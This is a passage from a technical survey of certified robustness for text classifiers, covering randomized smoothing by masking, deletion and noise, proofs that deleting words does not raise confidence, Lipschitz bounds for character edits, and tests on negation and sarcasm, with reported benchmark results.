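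The best RanMASK results on SST came from a version that uses a language model to find words that look out of place and masks them more often, because an attacker may have put them there. This raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%. But the masking certificate does not apply to this version, because the formula for Δ assumes that every choice of visible words is equally likely.

### Noise on vectors and positions

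Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend smoothing to changes in word order and to inserted words. They describe each attack as a change to the word vectors, a change to their positions, or both, and choose the random noise to match:

| Change to the text | Random noise |
|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | Staircase-shaped noise on the vectors, which makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones |
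| Reordering words | Random reordering, with equal probabilities |
| Inserting words | Gaussian (bell-curve) noise on the vectors, because an inserted word may be any word |

With Gaussian noise, the size of the majority translates directly into a safe distance. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading labels, the label is safe for any movement of the vectors up to a Euclidean distance of

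R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. Adding noise with σ = 1 to the two coordinates of "good" in "the movie was good" leaves the toy classifier's score positive in 76% of cases, so R is about 0.71. This matches the limit calculated directly for a Euclidean ball around "good". The formula is exact here because the toy classifier is linear. For a real network, it may give a radius smaller than the true safe distance.

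Zhang, Hong and colleagues tested LSTMs and BERT on AG News, Amazon reviews and IMDB, and report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. This average covers several kinds of change, each with its own measure of size, so it doesn't correspond to any particular number of changed words.

The certificates also cover less than the list of operations suggests. An inserted word shifts every later word by one position, so a small edit can greatly change the sequence of vectors. Huang, Marchant and colleagues calculate that Text-CRS cannot certify even one edit in a text of more than two words if the attacker may choose between inserting, deleting and replacing a word.

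### Votes by a large language model

Because smoothing needs only labels, it can be used with a language model that its owner does not release. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply it to GPT-3.5. Their method works in five steps:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. The method selects some of these words at random and replaces them with synonyms, mostly from WordNet.
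3. It turns each altered copy into a sentence vector and groups copies with similar vectors.
4. It discards all copies outside the largest group, because their meaning may have changed.
5. GPT-3.5 labels the remaining copies, and the majority label wins.

The experiments used 2,000 texts from each of three collections and 1,000 altered copies per text. One collection, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems, where the "label" is the numerical answer. The table gives the average number of word changes for which each method reports a certificate. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words. Both earlier methods also worked on the shortened texts.

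| Method | SST | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Like RanMASK, CluCERT multiplies Δ by a factor and replaces that factor with p. Wang, Jin and colleagues justify the replacement by assuming that whether a copy shows a changed word is roughly independent of the copy's label. An attacker who picks the words that matter most violates this assumption, as in the seven-word example.

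Another problem with drawing synonyms for the hidden words is that it violates the proof's assumption that the original and altered texts produce identical copies whenever the changed words are hidden. Masks satisfy this assumption because they look the same whatever they cover. But if "good" becomes "movie" and the method then replaces that word, it draws a synonym of "movie" instead of "good". The changed word can therefore influence every copy, even those in which it is hidden. SAFER avoids this problem by measuring how much the sampling sets overlap.

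The selection steps also depend on the text. Changing one word may alter which words the language model rates as important, or which group of copies is largest, and the proof covers neither effect. The reported numbers count changes to the shortened text, not to the user's original text. They are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as certificates.

CluCERT did make attacks less successful. With the language model Vicuna on AG News, the TextBugger attack succeeded against 29.8% of texts, compared with 47.1% for RanMASK. The mathematics results are harder to interpret, even if the numbers are right, because a certificate covering any changed word would require the model to give the same answer after "three apples" is changed to "four apples".

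### The cost of voting

#### Calls to the model

RanMASK runs the base classifier 6,000 times to predict a label and certify it, and SAFER runs it 5,000 times. IBP needs about as much computation as two runs. CluCERT makes 1,000 copies of each text, so a collection of 2,000 texts needs up to two million calls to GPT-3.5. CluCERT prepares its copies about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model, but it still needs GPT-3.5 to label the copies.

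A voting classifier can use fewer copies when it only has to predict a label. Zeng and colleagues used 100 in their attack tests. But the certificate applies to the vote over all possible copies, and a small sample may give a different result. If an attack lowers the label's exact vote share to 51%, the certificate still holds, but the label will lose a vote among 100 copies about 38% of the time.

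#### Accuracy

Hiding more words lets more changes be certified but leaves the base classifier less text to classify from. Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested RanMASK on five text collections, using 5,000 masked copies of each text. Each RanMASK cell gives clean accuracy, then the median number of certified changes.

| Texts | Average words | Ordinary RoBERTa | 80% hidden | 90% hidden | 95% hidden |
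|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9% / 2 | 92.4% / 4 | 88.9% / 4 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 90.2% / 1 | 86.9% / 2 | 50.0% / 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.9% / 3 | 97.7% / 6 | 96.1% / 11 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.7% / 3 | 97.9% / 6 | 95.6% / 10 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 93.1% / 2 | 92.1% / 4 | 90.1% / 7 |

The task matters more than the length of the text. Spam emails and IMDB reviews have almost the same average length, but with 95% of the words hidden, the classifier still recognises spam and does no better than guessing on reviews. With 80% and 90% hidden, the median certificates for spam are the largest that the formula allows. A spam email probably contains many signs that it is spam, so a few visible words are enough, whereas the sentiment of a review may depend on a handful of words that most masked copies hide.

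#### Short texts

"The movie was good" illustrates the difficulty. If each copy shows three of the four words, "good" is visible in three quarters of the copies, so p = 3/4. But any changed word is also visible in three quarters of them, so Δ = 3/4 and there is no certificate. If each copy shows one word, Δ falls to 1/4, but three of the four copies hide "good" and the vote is negative. No choice of k gives a certificate, and none should, because a masking certificate covers replacement by any word, and replacing "good" with "movie" would remove the praise. SAFER can certify this text against synonyms. If "good", "nice" and "fine" share one sampling set, every copy is positive whichever of them the text contains.

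A two-word text with one word visible cannot have a masking certificate, because Δ is 1/2 and p would have to exceed 1. For a three-word text with one word visible, p must exceed 0.83, so each word on its own has to produce the right label.

With 90% of the words hidden, accuracy on AG News fell by 2.8 points for the shortest group of texts and 1.9 points for the longest, but on IMDB the loss rose with length, from 5.2 to 7.6 points. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) argue that a single rate for all texts is a poor compromise. They use a related method that deletes words, and vary the deletion rate with the length of the text.

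Masking certificates also require the altered text to have as many words as the original, because the proof compares the two texts position by position. Inserting even one word puts a text outside the certificate.

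## Deleting words

When a word is replaced with a listed synonym, the list gives some reason to expect the right label to stay the same, but deletion has no such list. A classifier should keep its decision when an unimportant word is deleted, and should change the label or at least become less confident when the words that justify the decision are deleted. The toy classifier does both for "the movie was good". Deleting "the" leaves the score at 1, and deleting "good" lowers it to −1.

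To check both demands together, someone would have to mark the words that justify the label in every text. Researchers have instead checked each demand separately and treated all words alike. Some prove that deleting words never makes the classifier more confident, and others prove that deleting any small number of words leaves the label unchanged.

### Confident predictions from a few words

A classifier is under-sensitive if it keeps or strengthens a prediction after losing words that should matter. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words step by step and found that models for several language tasks could become more confident as large parts of the text disappeared. For SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, they deleted words from the second sentence, the hypothesis.

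In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that judges whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. They found that the classifier can remain as confident, or become more confident, when words are deleted from the premise. In one example, the premise is "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis is "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". The classifier gave "follows" a probability of 86.4% for the full premise and 91.9% after some of its words were deleted. For 20% of the SNLI test set, a search could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the classifier's confidence. The search did not try every combination, so larger deletions may have been possible.

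A classifier that needs so little of the premise has probably learned accidental patterns in its training data. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this, because the test data usually contain the same patterns.

### Proving that no deletion raises confidence

Let ŷ be the label that the classifier gives the full text x, and P(ŷ | x) its probability. Welbl and colleagues require that

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ made by deleting words from x.

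Unlike local robustness, this condition concerns the probability of a label and allows the predicted label to change. It also sets no limit on how many words can be deleted, so a 20-word premise has about a million shortened versions.

The experiments use the decomposable attention model, which compares two sentences word by word. For each word in one sentence, attention produces a weighted average of the word vectors in the other. A small network turns each word and its average into a new vector. The model adds up these vectors for each sentence, and another small network computes the label scores from the two sums.

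#### One deletion

When a premise word disappears, the attention weights on the remaining words have to add up to 1 again. If a hypothesis word gave weight P_r to the deleted word r, its weight on each remaining word j becomes

P_j / (1 − P_r).

For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first word is deleted, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4. The method calculates the exact average for each possible deletion and records the lowest and highest value of every coordinate. It then uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to carry these limits through the rest of the network.

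#### Several deletions

When several words are deleted, there are too many combinations to calculate one by one, but simple limits hold for all of them. Whichever premise words remain, their weights are positive and add up to 1, so each coordinate of their weighted average lies between the lowest and highest values of that coordinate among the premise words.

Deleting a premise word always lowers the sum over the premise words, because the network that produces the terms ends in softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive. If at least one word is deleted and at least one remains, the sum in each coordinate is at least the smallest term and at most the full sum minus the smallest term. For example, if a coordinate has the terms 1, 2 and 4, its sum after deletion lies between 1 and 6.

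If the resulting upper limit on the probability of ŷ is no higher than its original probability, the proof is complete. Checking 300 SNLI pairs this way took 3 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for classifying them. A beam search for violations took 505 seconds. An exhaustive search took almost 13 hours, even though it stopped work on each pair at the first violation or after 200,000 versions.

### How many predictions pass

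Welbl and colleagues compared several ways of training the classifier on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar collection with longer premises. In the table, "proved" is the share of pairs that the classifier labels correctly and for which IBP proves the condition. "Not refuted" is the share that it labels correctly and for which the beam search finds no violation.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | SNLI proved | SNLI not refuted | MNLI accuracy | MNLI proved | MNLI not refuted |
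|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 60.0% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| Random deletions added to the data | 76.4% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 62.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Adversarial, with beam search | 76.1% | 5.5% | 23.8% | 58.7% | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| Entropy regularisation | 77.3% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 60.7% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| IBP training | 75.5% | 18.4% | 19.3% | 45.0% | 17.4% | 19.1% |

Feng and colleagues proposed entropy regularisation, which discourages overconfident predictions. IBP training adds a penalty whenever the upper limit on the correct label's probability when words are deleted exceeds its probability for the full text. The number of deletions this limit covers rises from one word to 48 during training.

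After ordinary training, the beam search found violations for all but about 4% of the SNLI pairs that the classifier labelled correctly. Hardly any pairs were left to prove, so loose bounds are not the main reason for the low figures.

After adversarial training, IBP's bounds can miss most of the pairs that meet the condition. Welbl and colleagues could try every deletion for SNLI premises of at most 12 words. The condition held for 31.9% of these pairs after adversarial training, compared with 20.7% after IBP training and 5.1% after ordinary training. But IBP could prove it for only 5.1% of the pairs after adversarial training, compared with 19.3% after IBP training. Adversarial training was far less successful on MNLI, where premises are about six words longer on average and its search covers a smaller share of the possible deletions.

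On MNLI, IBP training also cost 15 points of accuracy. With three labels, 45% is not far above guessing.

### Whether confidence should never rise

Welbl and colleagues deliberately chose a weak condition. They considered requiring confidence to fall with each deleted word, but deleting a word such as "the" may rightly leave it unchanged. They accept that even the weaker condition has exceptions. For example, removing "somewhat" from "somewhat good" should make a positive label more certain, though they report such words are very rare in their data.

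Other exceptions may be more common. In a mixed review, deleting a complaint should raise confidence in a positive label. The SNLI label for "neither follows nor contradicts" is a particular problem, because a premise with less information usually leaves more hypotheses undecided. Suppose the premise is "a man sleeps on a bench" and the hypothesis is "a man is tired". A reader may hesitate between "follows" and "neither". If deletion leaves only "a man", "neither" is clearly right, and a good classifier would become more confident in it.

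The condition also counts any rise as a violation, however small. The toy classifier gives "the film was good" a score of 0.8, and deleting "film" raises it to 1. If a score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the probability of the positive label rises from 69% to 73%. This violates the condition but is little evidence that the classifier has learned the wrong thing. Allowing small increases would remove such cases.

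A more serious weakness is that the condition only forbids increases in confidence. A classifier that ignores the premise is as under-sensitive to it as possible, yet it always meets the condition because deleting words from the premise never changes its probability. A proof therefore rules out one symptom of under-sensitivity but does not show that the classifier uses the words it should. Testing that would require confidence to fall when certain words are deleted, and someone would have to choose those words.

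### Votes over shortened texts

Proving that a label stays the same under deletions is easy if only a few deletions are allowed. A text of 100 words has only 5,051 versions with at most two words deleted, counting the original, so the classifier can be run on all of them. Insertions are much harder to enumerate. With the 50,265 entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary, the same text has more than five million versions with one extra word.

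Edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. "The movie was good" and "movie was very good" are at distance 2, because deleting "The" and inserting "very" turns the first into the second.

Masking certificates cover only substitutions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) also covers insertions and deletions. It deletes words or other elements at random and takes a vote over the classifier's labels for the shortened copies. It was designed for detecting malicious software, with two possible labels. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues extended it to texts and any number of labels.

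#### Deriving the certificate

Suppose the method deletes each word independently with probability q, and a share p of all possible copies, weighted by their probability, receives the winning label. An attacker substitutes r words. As with masking, the original and altered texts give identical copies when all r substituted words disappear, which happens with probability qʳ. Only the remaining share of copies, 1 − qʳ, can change their votes. The label therefore keeps a majority if

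p − (1 − qʳ) > 1/2, or equivalently qʳ > 1.5 − p.

For q = 0.9 and p = 0.98, the right-hand side is 0.52. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.531 and 0.9⁷ about 0.478, the certificate covers six substitutions.

If the attacker inserts r words instead, random deletion removes all of them with probability qʳ. Copies with none of the inserted words have the same probabilities as copies of the original, so the label's share is at least qʳp.

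If the attacker deletes r words, a share qʳ of the original text's copies already lack those words. These copies have the same probabilities among themselves as copies of the shortened text. In the worst case, the classifier assigns the winning label to every other copy of the original, so that label's share of the shortened text's copies is at least (p − 1 + qʳ)/qʳ.

Requiring each share to exceed one half gives these conditions:

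| Change | Condition | Largest r for q = 0.9 and p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions only | qʳ > 1.5 − p | 6 |
| Insertions only | qʳ > 1/(2p) | 6 |
| Deletions only | qʳ > 2(1 − p) | 30 |

The certificate is much larger for deletions than for substitutions because the voting classifier already works with copies of the text that are missing most of its words. A copy of a 100-word text contains 10 words on average, or 7 if the attacker first deletes 30 words from the text.

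Substitutions are the worst case for a mixture of edits because each one removes a word and adds another but counts as a single edit. The condition for substitutions therefore covers every combination of up to r edits. With more than two labels, a separate upper limit on the runner-up's share of the votes can give a larger radius. For example, at q = 0.9, a winner with 80% of the votes is safe against three edits if nothing else is known, and against four if no other label has more than 10%.

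#### What a deletion certificate implies

As with masking, no deletion rate can or should certify the positive label of "the movie was good". A copy is positive only if it keeps "good", which happens with probability 1 − q. The condition for one edit is then q > 0.5 + q, which is impossible.

In general, a certificate for one deletion proves that the label does not depend on any single word, including the most important one. This is desirable only for texts that repeat the same evidence. Huang, Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that a text's sentiment may depend on one adjective, whereas the signs of fake news are usually spread over more of the text.

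### Certified edits and their cost

The CERT-ED experiments used RoBERTa. Each text's label was chosen using 1,000 shortened copies of the text and certified using another 4,000, at 95% confidence. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then the median number of certified edits.

| Texts | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.3% / 2 | 91.7% / 3 | 87.8% / 3 | 25.1% / 0 |
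| IMDB | 89.6% / 1 | 88.3% / 2 | 85.6% / 3 | 68.0% / 6 |
| Spam emails | 97.8% / 3 | 97.8% / 6 | 97.8% / 10 | 84.2% / 25 |
| Unreliable news | 98.9% / 3 | 98.3% / 6 | 96.1% / 10 | 86.9% / 19 |
| Satirical news | 95.6% / 2 | 93.2% / 5 | 92.1% / 8 | 85.8% / 16 |

At a 99% deletion rate, a copy of an AG News text of average length keeps less than one word on average, and the classifier does no better than guessing among the four labels. A spam email of average length still keeps about two words per copy, and the classifier can often recognise it from those.

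Up to a rate of 95%, the medians are within one edit of those for masking, even though they also cover insertions and deletions. Deletion also preserves accuracy better on IMDB. With 95% of the words deleted, the classifier is right 85.6% of the time, but with 95% masked, its accuracy is no better than chance. Huang, Marchant and colleagues suggest that many masks may confuse the base model. On the short texts of AG News, masking did slightly better at the higher rates, perhaps because it preserves the text's length and the positions of the visible words.

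Deletion also takes less computation than masking, because the model processes only the words that remain. Certifying an IMDB review on one graphics card took 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, which uses masking.

At a rate of 90%, CERT-ED kept higher accuracy than RanMASK on all five collections under three attacks that substitute words or alter characters. Under Clare, an attack that can also insert words, RanMASK kept 77.3% accuracy on AG News and CERT-ED 67.9%, although only CERT-ED has certificates for insertions. The classifiers' different speeds complicate these comparisons, because each attack had a time limit and a timeout counted as a successful defence. Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED, the faster classifier, and 4,253 to RanMASK, so it searched more thoroughly when attacking CERT-ED.

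### Deletion rates that depend on length

A deletion rate of 90% leaves about two words of a 20-word text and 40 words of a 400-word text. *AdaptDel* therefore raises the rate for long texts. For IMDB, one version uses

rate = the larger of 0.9 and 1 − 23/n,

where n is the number of words. Reviews of up to 230 words have a rate of 90%. Longer reviews keep 23 words on average, whatever their length. The rate does not fall for short texts, because a low rate would leave them without certificates.

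A variable deletion rate complicates the proof, because inserting or deleting a word can change the rate for the whole text. Adding one word to a 460-word review raises the rate from 95% to about 95.01%. This slightly changes the probability of producing a given shortened copy, by an amount that depends on how many words the copy keeps. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the winning label's votes come from the copies that lose the most probability. Their algorithm repeats this calculation for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r edits, and increases r until one combination fails.

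A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The table gives clean accuracy and the mean number of certified edits, with misclassified texts counted as zero. The Yelp reviews have five possible labels.

| Texts | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6% / 0.75 | 57.0% / 0.99 | 56.2% / 0.77 |
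| IMDB | 88.3% / 2.35 | 88.0% / 2.86 | 88.1% / 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 97.8% / 5.03 | 97.7% / 6.25 | 96.9% / 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 98.2% / 4.94 | 97.9% / 5.65 | 95.1% / 10.69 |

On Yelp, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier reached 69.3% accuracy. Every method scored more than 10 points lower and certified fewer than one edit on average.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues emphasise that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grows by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a long text, each additional edit multiplies this number by roughly ten million, so the largest increase corresponds to about four more edits. Much of the improvement comes from deleting more words, which does not require a variable rate. For spam emails, the median certificate covers at least 10³⁸·⁷ texts with CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate and 10⁷²·⁷ with AdaptDel+. But raising CERT-ED's fixed rate to 95% gives 10⁶⁷·⁰,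 with no loss of accuracy.

AdaptDel+ also shortens the copies, so computing a certificate takes about 1.8 to 2.5 seconds per text, depending on the collection. Finding the best number of words to keep takes another 8 to 12 hours, once per collection.

### Deletion as a change of vectors and positions

Text-CRS, by Zhang, Hong and colleagues, adds noise to word vectors and their positions, and it has a separate theorem for deletion. It treats deleting a word as setting the word's vector to zero and then moving the empty slot to the end of the text. To match these two steps, the method randomly sets some vectors to zero and shuffles the words. The theorem guarantees that the label stays the same if the number of deleted words and the total distance that words move are both within their limits.

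If p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading labels, the limit on the number of deletions is the largest δ for which

C(z, δ) ≤ p_A / p_B.

Here C(z, δ) is the number of ways to choose δ words out of z. The value of z depends on the deletion rate and p_B, and for a long text it is usually the full length. For z = 100 and δ = 2, the winning label must have at least 4,950 times the runner-up's share. The condition therefore becomes stricter as texts grow longer, unlike the condition for random deletion at a fixed rate, which does not depend on length.

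The limit on movement is an even greater obstacle. Suppose a text fills a model's 100-word input and the attacker deletes the first word. The empty slot moves 99 places back and the other 99 words each move one place forward, for a total of 198 places. The theorem allows at most 100, even if the vote is unanimous. A deletion near the end moves far fewer words and may stay within the limit.

For deletion, Zhang, Hong and colleagues report certified accuracies of up to 94.6% on AG News and 91.4% on IMDB, using BERT and 100,000 copies of each text. Like the method's average accuracy, these figures are not for a fixed number of changed words. They also tested Text-CRS on texts from which an attack had deleted words until an undefended model made a mistake. Text-CRS correctly labelled and certified an average of 77.1% of these texts.

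### Character edits without a vote

Voting needs thousands of runs of the model and leaves a small chance of a wrong certificate. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids both problems for a simple convolutional network that reads text character by character. (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance.) Its method, LipsLev, calculates a Lipschitz constant G, a limit on how much one edit can change the margin between two labels. If the margin is m, the label stays the same under up to m/G edits, rounded down.

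When the units are whole words, the most damaging edit to the toy classifier's input replaces "nice" with "film" and lowers the score by 2.4. "Good nice nice" scores 5.4, and 5.4/2.4 = 2.25, so its label survives any two edits. "The movie was good" scores only 1, so it has no certificate for even one edit.

For a network, the method multiplies one constant per layer. At the first layer, inserting or deleting a character can change the input by at most the length of the longest character vector, and replacing one can change it by at most the largest distance between two vectors. Later layers contain no characters to count, so the method uses a version of edit distance in which inserting or deleting a vector counts as its length and replacing one vector with another counts as the distance between them. The network adds up its values over all positions before the final layer, so it can handle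 texts of different lengths.

After ordinary training on SST, the constant was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how the method measured the vectors, and the method could not certify any text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide the output of each layer by its constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This lowered clean accuracy on held-out SST sentences from 86–89% to 63–67%.

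The table compares LipsLev with exhaustive search and with a version of IBP adapted to insertions and deletions. All accuracies are for specially trained networks, and each row uses the measure of vector length that gave LipsLev its best result for one edit.

| Texts | Clean accuracy | One edit, exhaustive search | One edit, IBP | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
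| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

LipsLev takes about a hundredth of a second or less per text. Exhaustive search takes 29 seconds on AG News and 16 minutes on Fake-News, where the comparison covers only 50 texts. For a single edit, exhaustive search is the better choice if there is time, because it gives the exact answer and certifies more texts. LipsLev is most useful for two or more edits, where there are too many possible edited texts to try.

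The experiments used networks with a single convolutional layer. Transformers are harder to analyze this way because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. They also usually take groups of characters as input, so editing one character can change how the model splits a word. Two character edits are a small change. Deleting the word "good" takes four character edits but counts as only one edit in a CERT-ED certificate for words.

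## What unchanged decisions do and do not show about meaning

Whether a classifier should make the same decision for every text in a neighbourhood depends on what the texts mean. Distances, word lists and edit counts capture meaning only roughly. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that the usual neighbourhoods cover little of what people would call robustness in language. They propose testing classifiers on linguistic phenomena such as negation instead.

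### Objections to the usual neighbourhoods

Some of their objections apply only to regions in embedding space:

| Objection | Ball around the word vectors | List of permitted replacements |
|---|---|---|
| A vector that matches no word can block a proof | Applies | Applies only if the proof encloses the words in a continuous shape |
| Paraphrases lie outside the neighbourhood | Applies | Applies |
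| Some texts inside deserve a different label | Applies | Depends on the list |
| Training treats all coordinates alike | Applies | Mostly does not apply |

The objection about paraphrases is the hardest to answer. Robustness at "the movie was good" may require a classifier to give "the film was nice" the same label, but it doesn't require that label for "an enjoyable thriller". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska add that rare words and constructions make up a large part of language, so word-for-word changes leave out much of what people write.

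Even when insertions and deletions are allowed, edit distance does not separate paraphrases from texts with a different meaning. "An enjoyable thriller" and "an awful thriller" are both four word edits away from "the movie was good". Every text of up to four words is within four edits of it, so a certificate that covered the paraphrase would require the same label for all of them. The boxes of Casadio and colleagues can also contain both paraphrases and sentences with a different meaning.

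The objection about labels is serious for balls, since a ball around "good" may contain "bad", but a list can leave "bad" out.

The last objection is that training for robustness on a cube can penalise a classifier for responding to a change in meaning. In the toy classifier, a cube of radius 1 around "good" contains both "nice" and "movie". Moving to "nice" changes the coordinates by 1 and −0.8, which nearly cancel, while moving to "movie" changes both by −1 and removes the praise. Training on the cube penalises the classifier for responding to either change. The box around "good", "nice" and "fine" excludes "movie", so training on it constrains the classifier less.

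La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suggest that treating all directions alike makes robust classifiers less accurate and worse at telling apart the senses of a word. They show that accuracy falls as the training radius grows, but do not test this explanation separately. Treating all directions alike cannot be the only cause, since BERT also lost accuracy when Dong and colleagues trained it on convex hulls around listed synonyms.

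### Robustness to a linguistic rule

Their alternative, local semantic robustness, starts from a linguistic rule R that turns a text s into a set of new texts S′. The new texts must still fit the task. An ideal judge, which the definition calls an oracle, would reject a risotto recipe among film reviews, for example. Let p be the classifier's performance on the task and p′ its performance on the new texts. The classifier is robust to the rule at s if

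the average of p′ over S′ is at least p − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.05, a classifier that labels 85 of 100 new texts correctly passes.

Editing a text can change its correct label, so a classifier's decision should not always be invariant. For example, a negation rule turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film". The correct label changes from positive to negative, so a classifier that keeps its original decision fails.

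The toy classifier cannot pass such a test, whatever vector we give to "not", because each word adds a fixed amount to the score. The word "not" would have to lower the score to make "not good" negative and raise it to make "not bad" positive. Yet the same classifier is provably robust to replacing "good" with "nice" or "fine".

The definition also uses an average, while a local robustness check covers the worst case. The two agree if p = 1 and τ = 0, because the average can then reach 1 only if every new text receives the correct label. If τ is above 0, they can differ greatly. For example, with p = 1, τ = 0.1 and a rule that replaces up to a quarter of a review's words with listed synonyms, BERT would pass on most of the IMDB reviews that Yang and colleagues tested, even though their search found counterexamples for most of them.

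### Tests on negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska wrote templates with known labels and filled the gaps from word lists. One negation template produces "This thriller movie is not very boring", which is labeled positive. Other templates combine praise and criticism, as in "A very poor plot for an extremely good movie", or use sarcasm, such as a request to throw the film into the ocean. They also used difficult sentences that Barnes and colleagues had collected from existing datasets.

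Twenty networks of each of four types were trained on SST. All the types reached about 90% accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but only 40% to 48% on the negation templates, where guessing between two labels would give about 50%. Some of the template labels are debatable, since "not very boring" is faint praise.

Adding sentences with negation to the training data raised accuracy on the templates from 48% to 64% for LSTMs and from 48% to 60% for networks with self-attention. Fully connected and convolutional networks hardly improved. In a separate comparison with 30 networks, this kind of training raised accuracy on negation from 49.2% to 54.9% but lowered ordinary test accuracy from 90.4% to 88.4%.

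#### Networks trained with IBP

To find out whether robustness in the usual sense helps with these phenomena, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained networks with interval bound propagation (IBP). Each coordinate could change by ε = 0.001 or 0.01, in an embedding with a diameter of about 3.17. The table gives average accuracy on the templates:

| Phenomenon | Network | Ordinary training | IBP, ε = 0.001 | IBP, ε = 0.01 |
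|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Fully connected | 40.3% | 38.5% | 42.5% |
| Negation | Convolutional | 37.5% | 49.5% | 47.2% |
| Mixed sentiment | Fully connected | 47.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| Mixed sentiment | Convolutional | 47.6% | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| Sarcasm | Fully connected | 51.4% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| Sarcasm | Convolutional | 48.0% | 63.5% | 16.5% |

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compare IBP-trained and ordinary networks twelve times, counting the comparisons on sentences from Barnes and colleagues, and mark four of the differences as significant. Three of the four favour ordinary training, but convolutional networks were significantly better at negation after IBP training. The results are therefore more mixed than the paper's description of the IBP-trained networks as comparable to the ordinary ones or worse.

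The sarcasm results are especially unstable. Across the 20 convolutional networks trained at ε = 0.001, the standard deviation was 40 percentage points. Both published sarcasm templates are negative. If most of the others are too, a network could score very high or very low just by preferring one label.

The experiment is also a weak test of the methods in the preceding sections. The larger radius is only 0.3% of the embedding's diameter, so most training regions probably contained no other word. The networks had three layers and about 40,000 parameters, and the two types tested with IBP were the ones that had failed to learn negation even from examples. None of the networks learned to keep the same decision across a set of synonyms. The results show that IBP training on small regions does not reliably teach a network to understand negation or sarcasm, though few researchers would have expected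 it to.

#### The effect of pretraining

BERT also had 90% accuracy on SST, but it did much better on the templates, with 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and 85% on sarcasm. On the sentences from Barnes and colleagues, the figures were 86%, 60% and 71%. Ordinary test accuracy therefore did not reveal the large difference in how the models handle these phenomena.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT's pretraining on large amounts of text matters more than its depth or its attention layers. A very deep LSTM without this pretraining reached only 58% on the negation templates, which fits their view. They fine-tuned only one BERT model, so the exact figures could change with another training run.

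### Synonym training and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT and RoBERTa to ignore listed word replacements, using the random replacements from SAFER, and then attacked the models in two ways. A synonym attack succeeds if the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps an answer that should have changed.

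In one example, BERT correctly classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. After "sameness" replaced "difference" in one of them, it still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Classifiers judge whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI, and whether two questions are duplicates in QQP.

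| Task | Model | Synonym attack, ordinary training | Synonym attack, SAFER training | Antonym attack, ordinary training | Antonym attack, SAFER training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT | 36.6% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 30.9% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| QQP | BERT | 21.2% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| QQP | RoBERTa | 18.9% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 46.1% |

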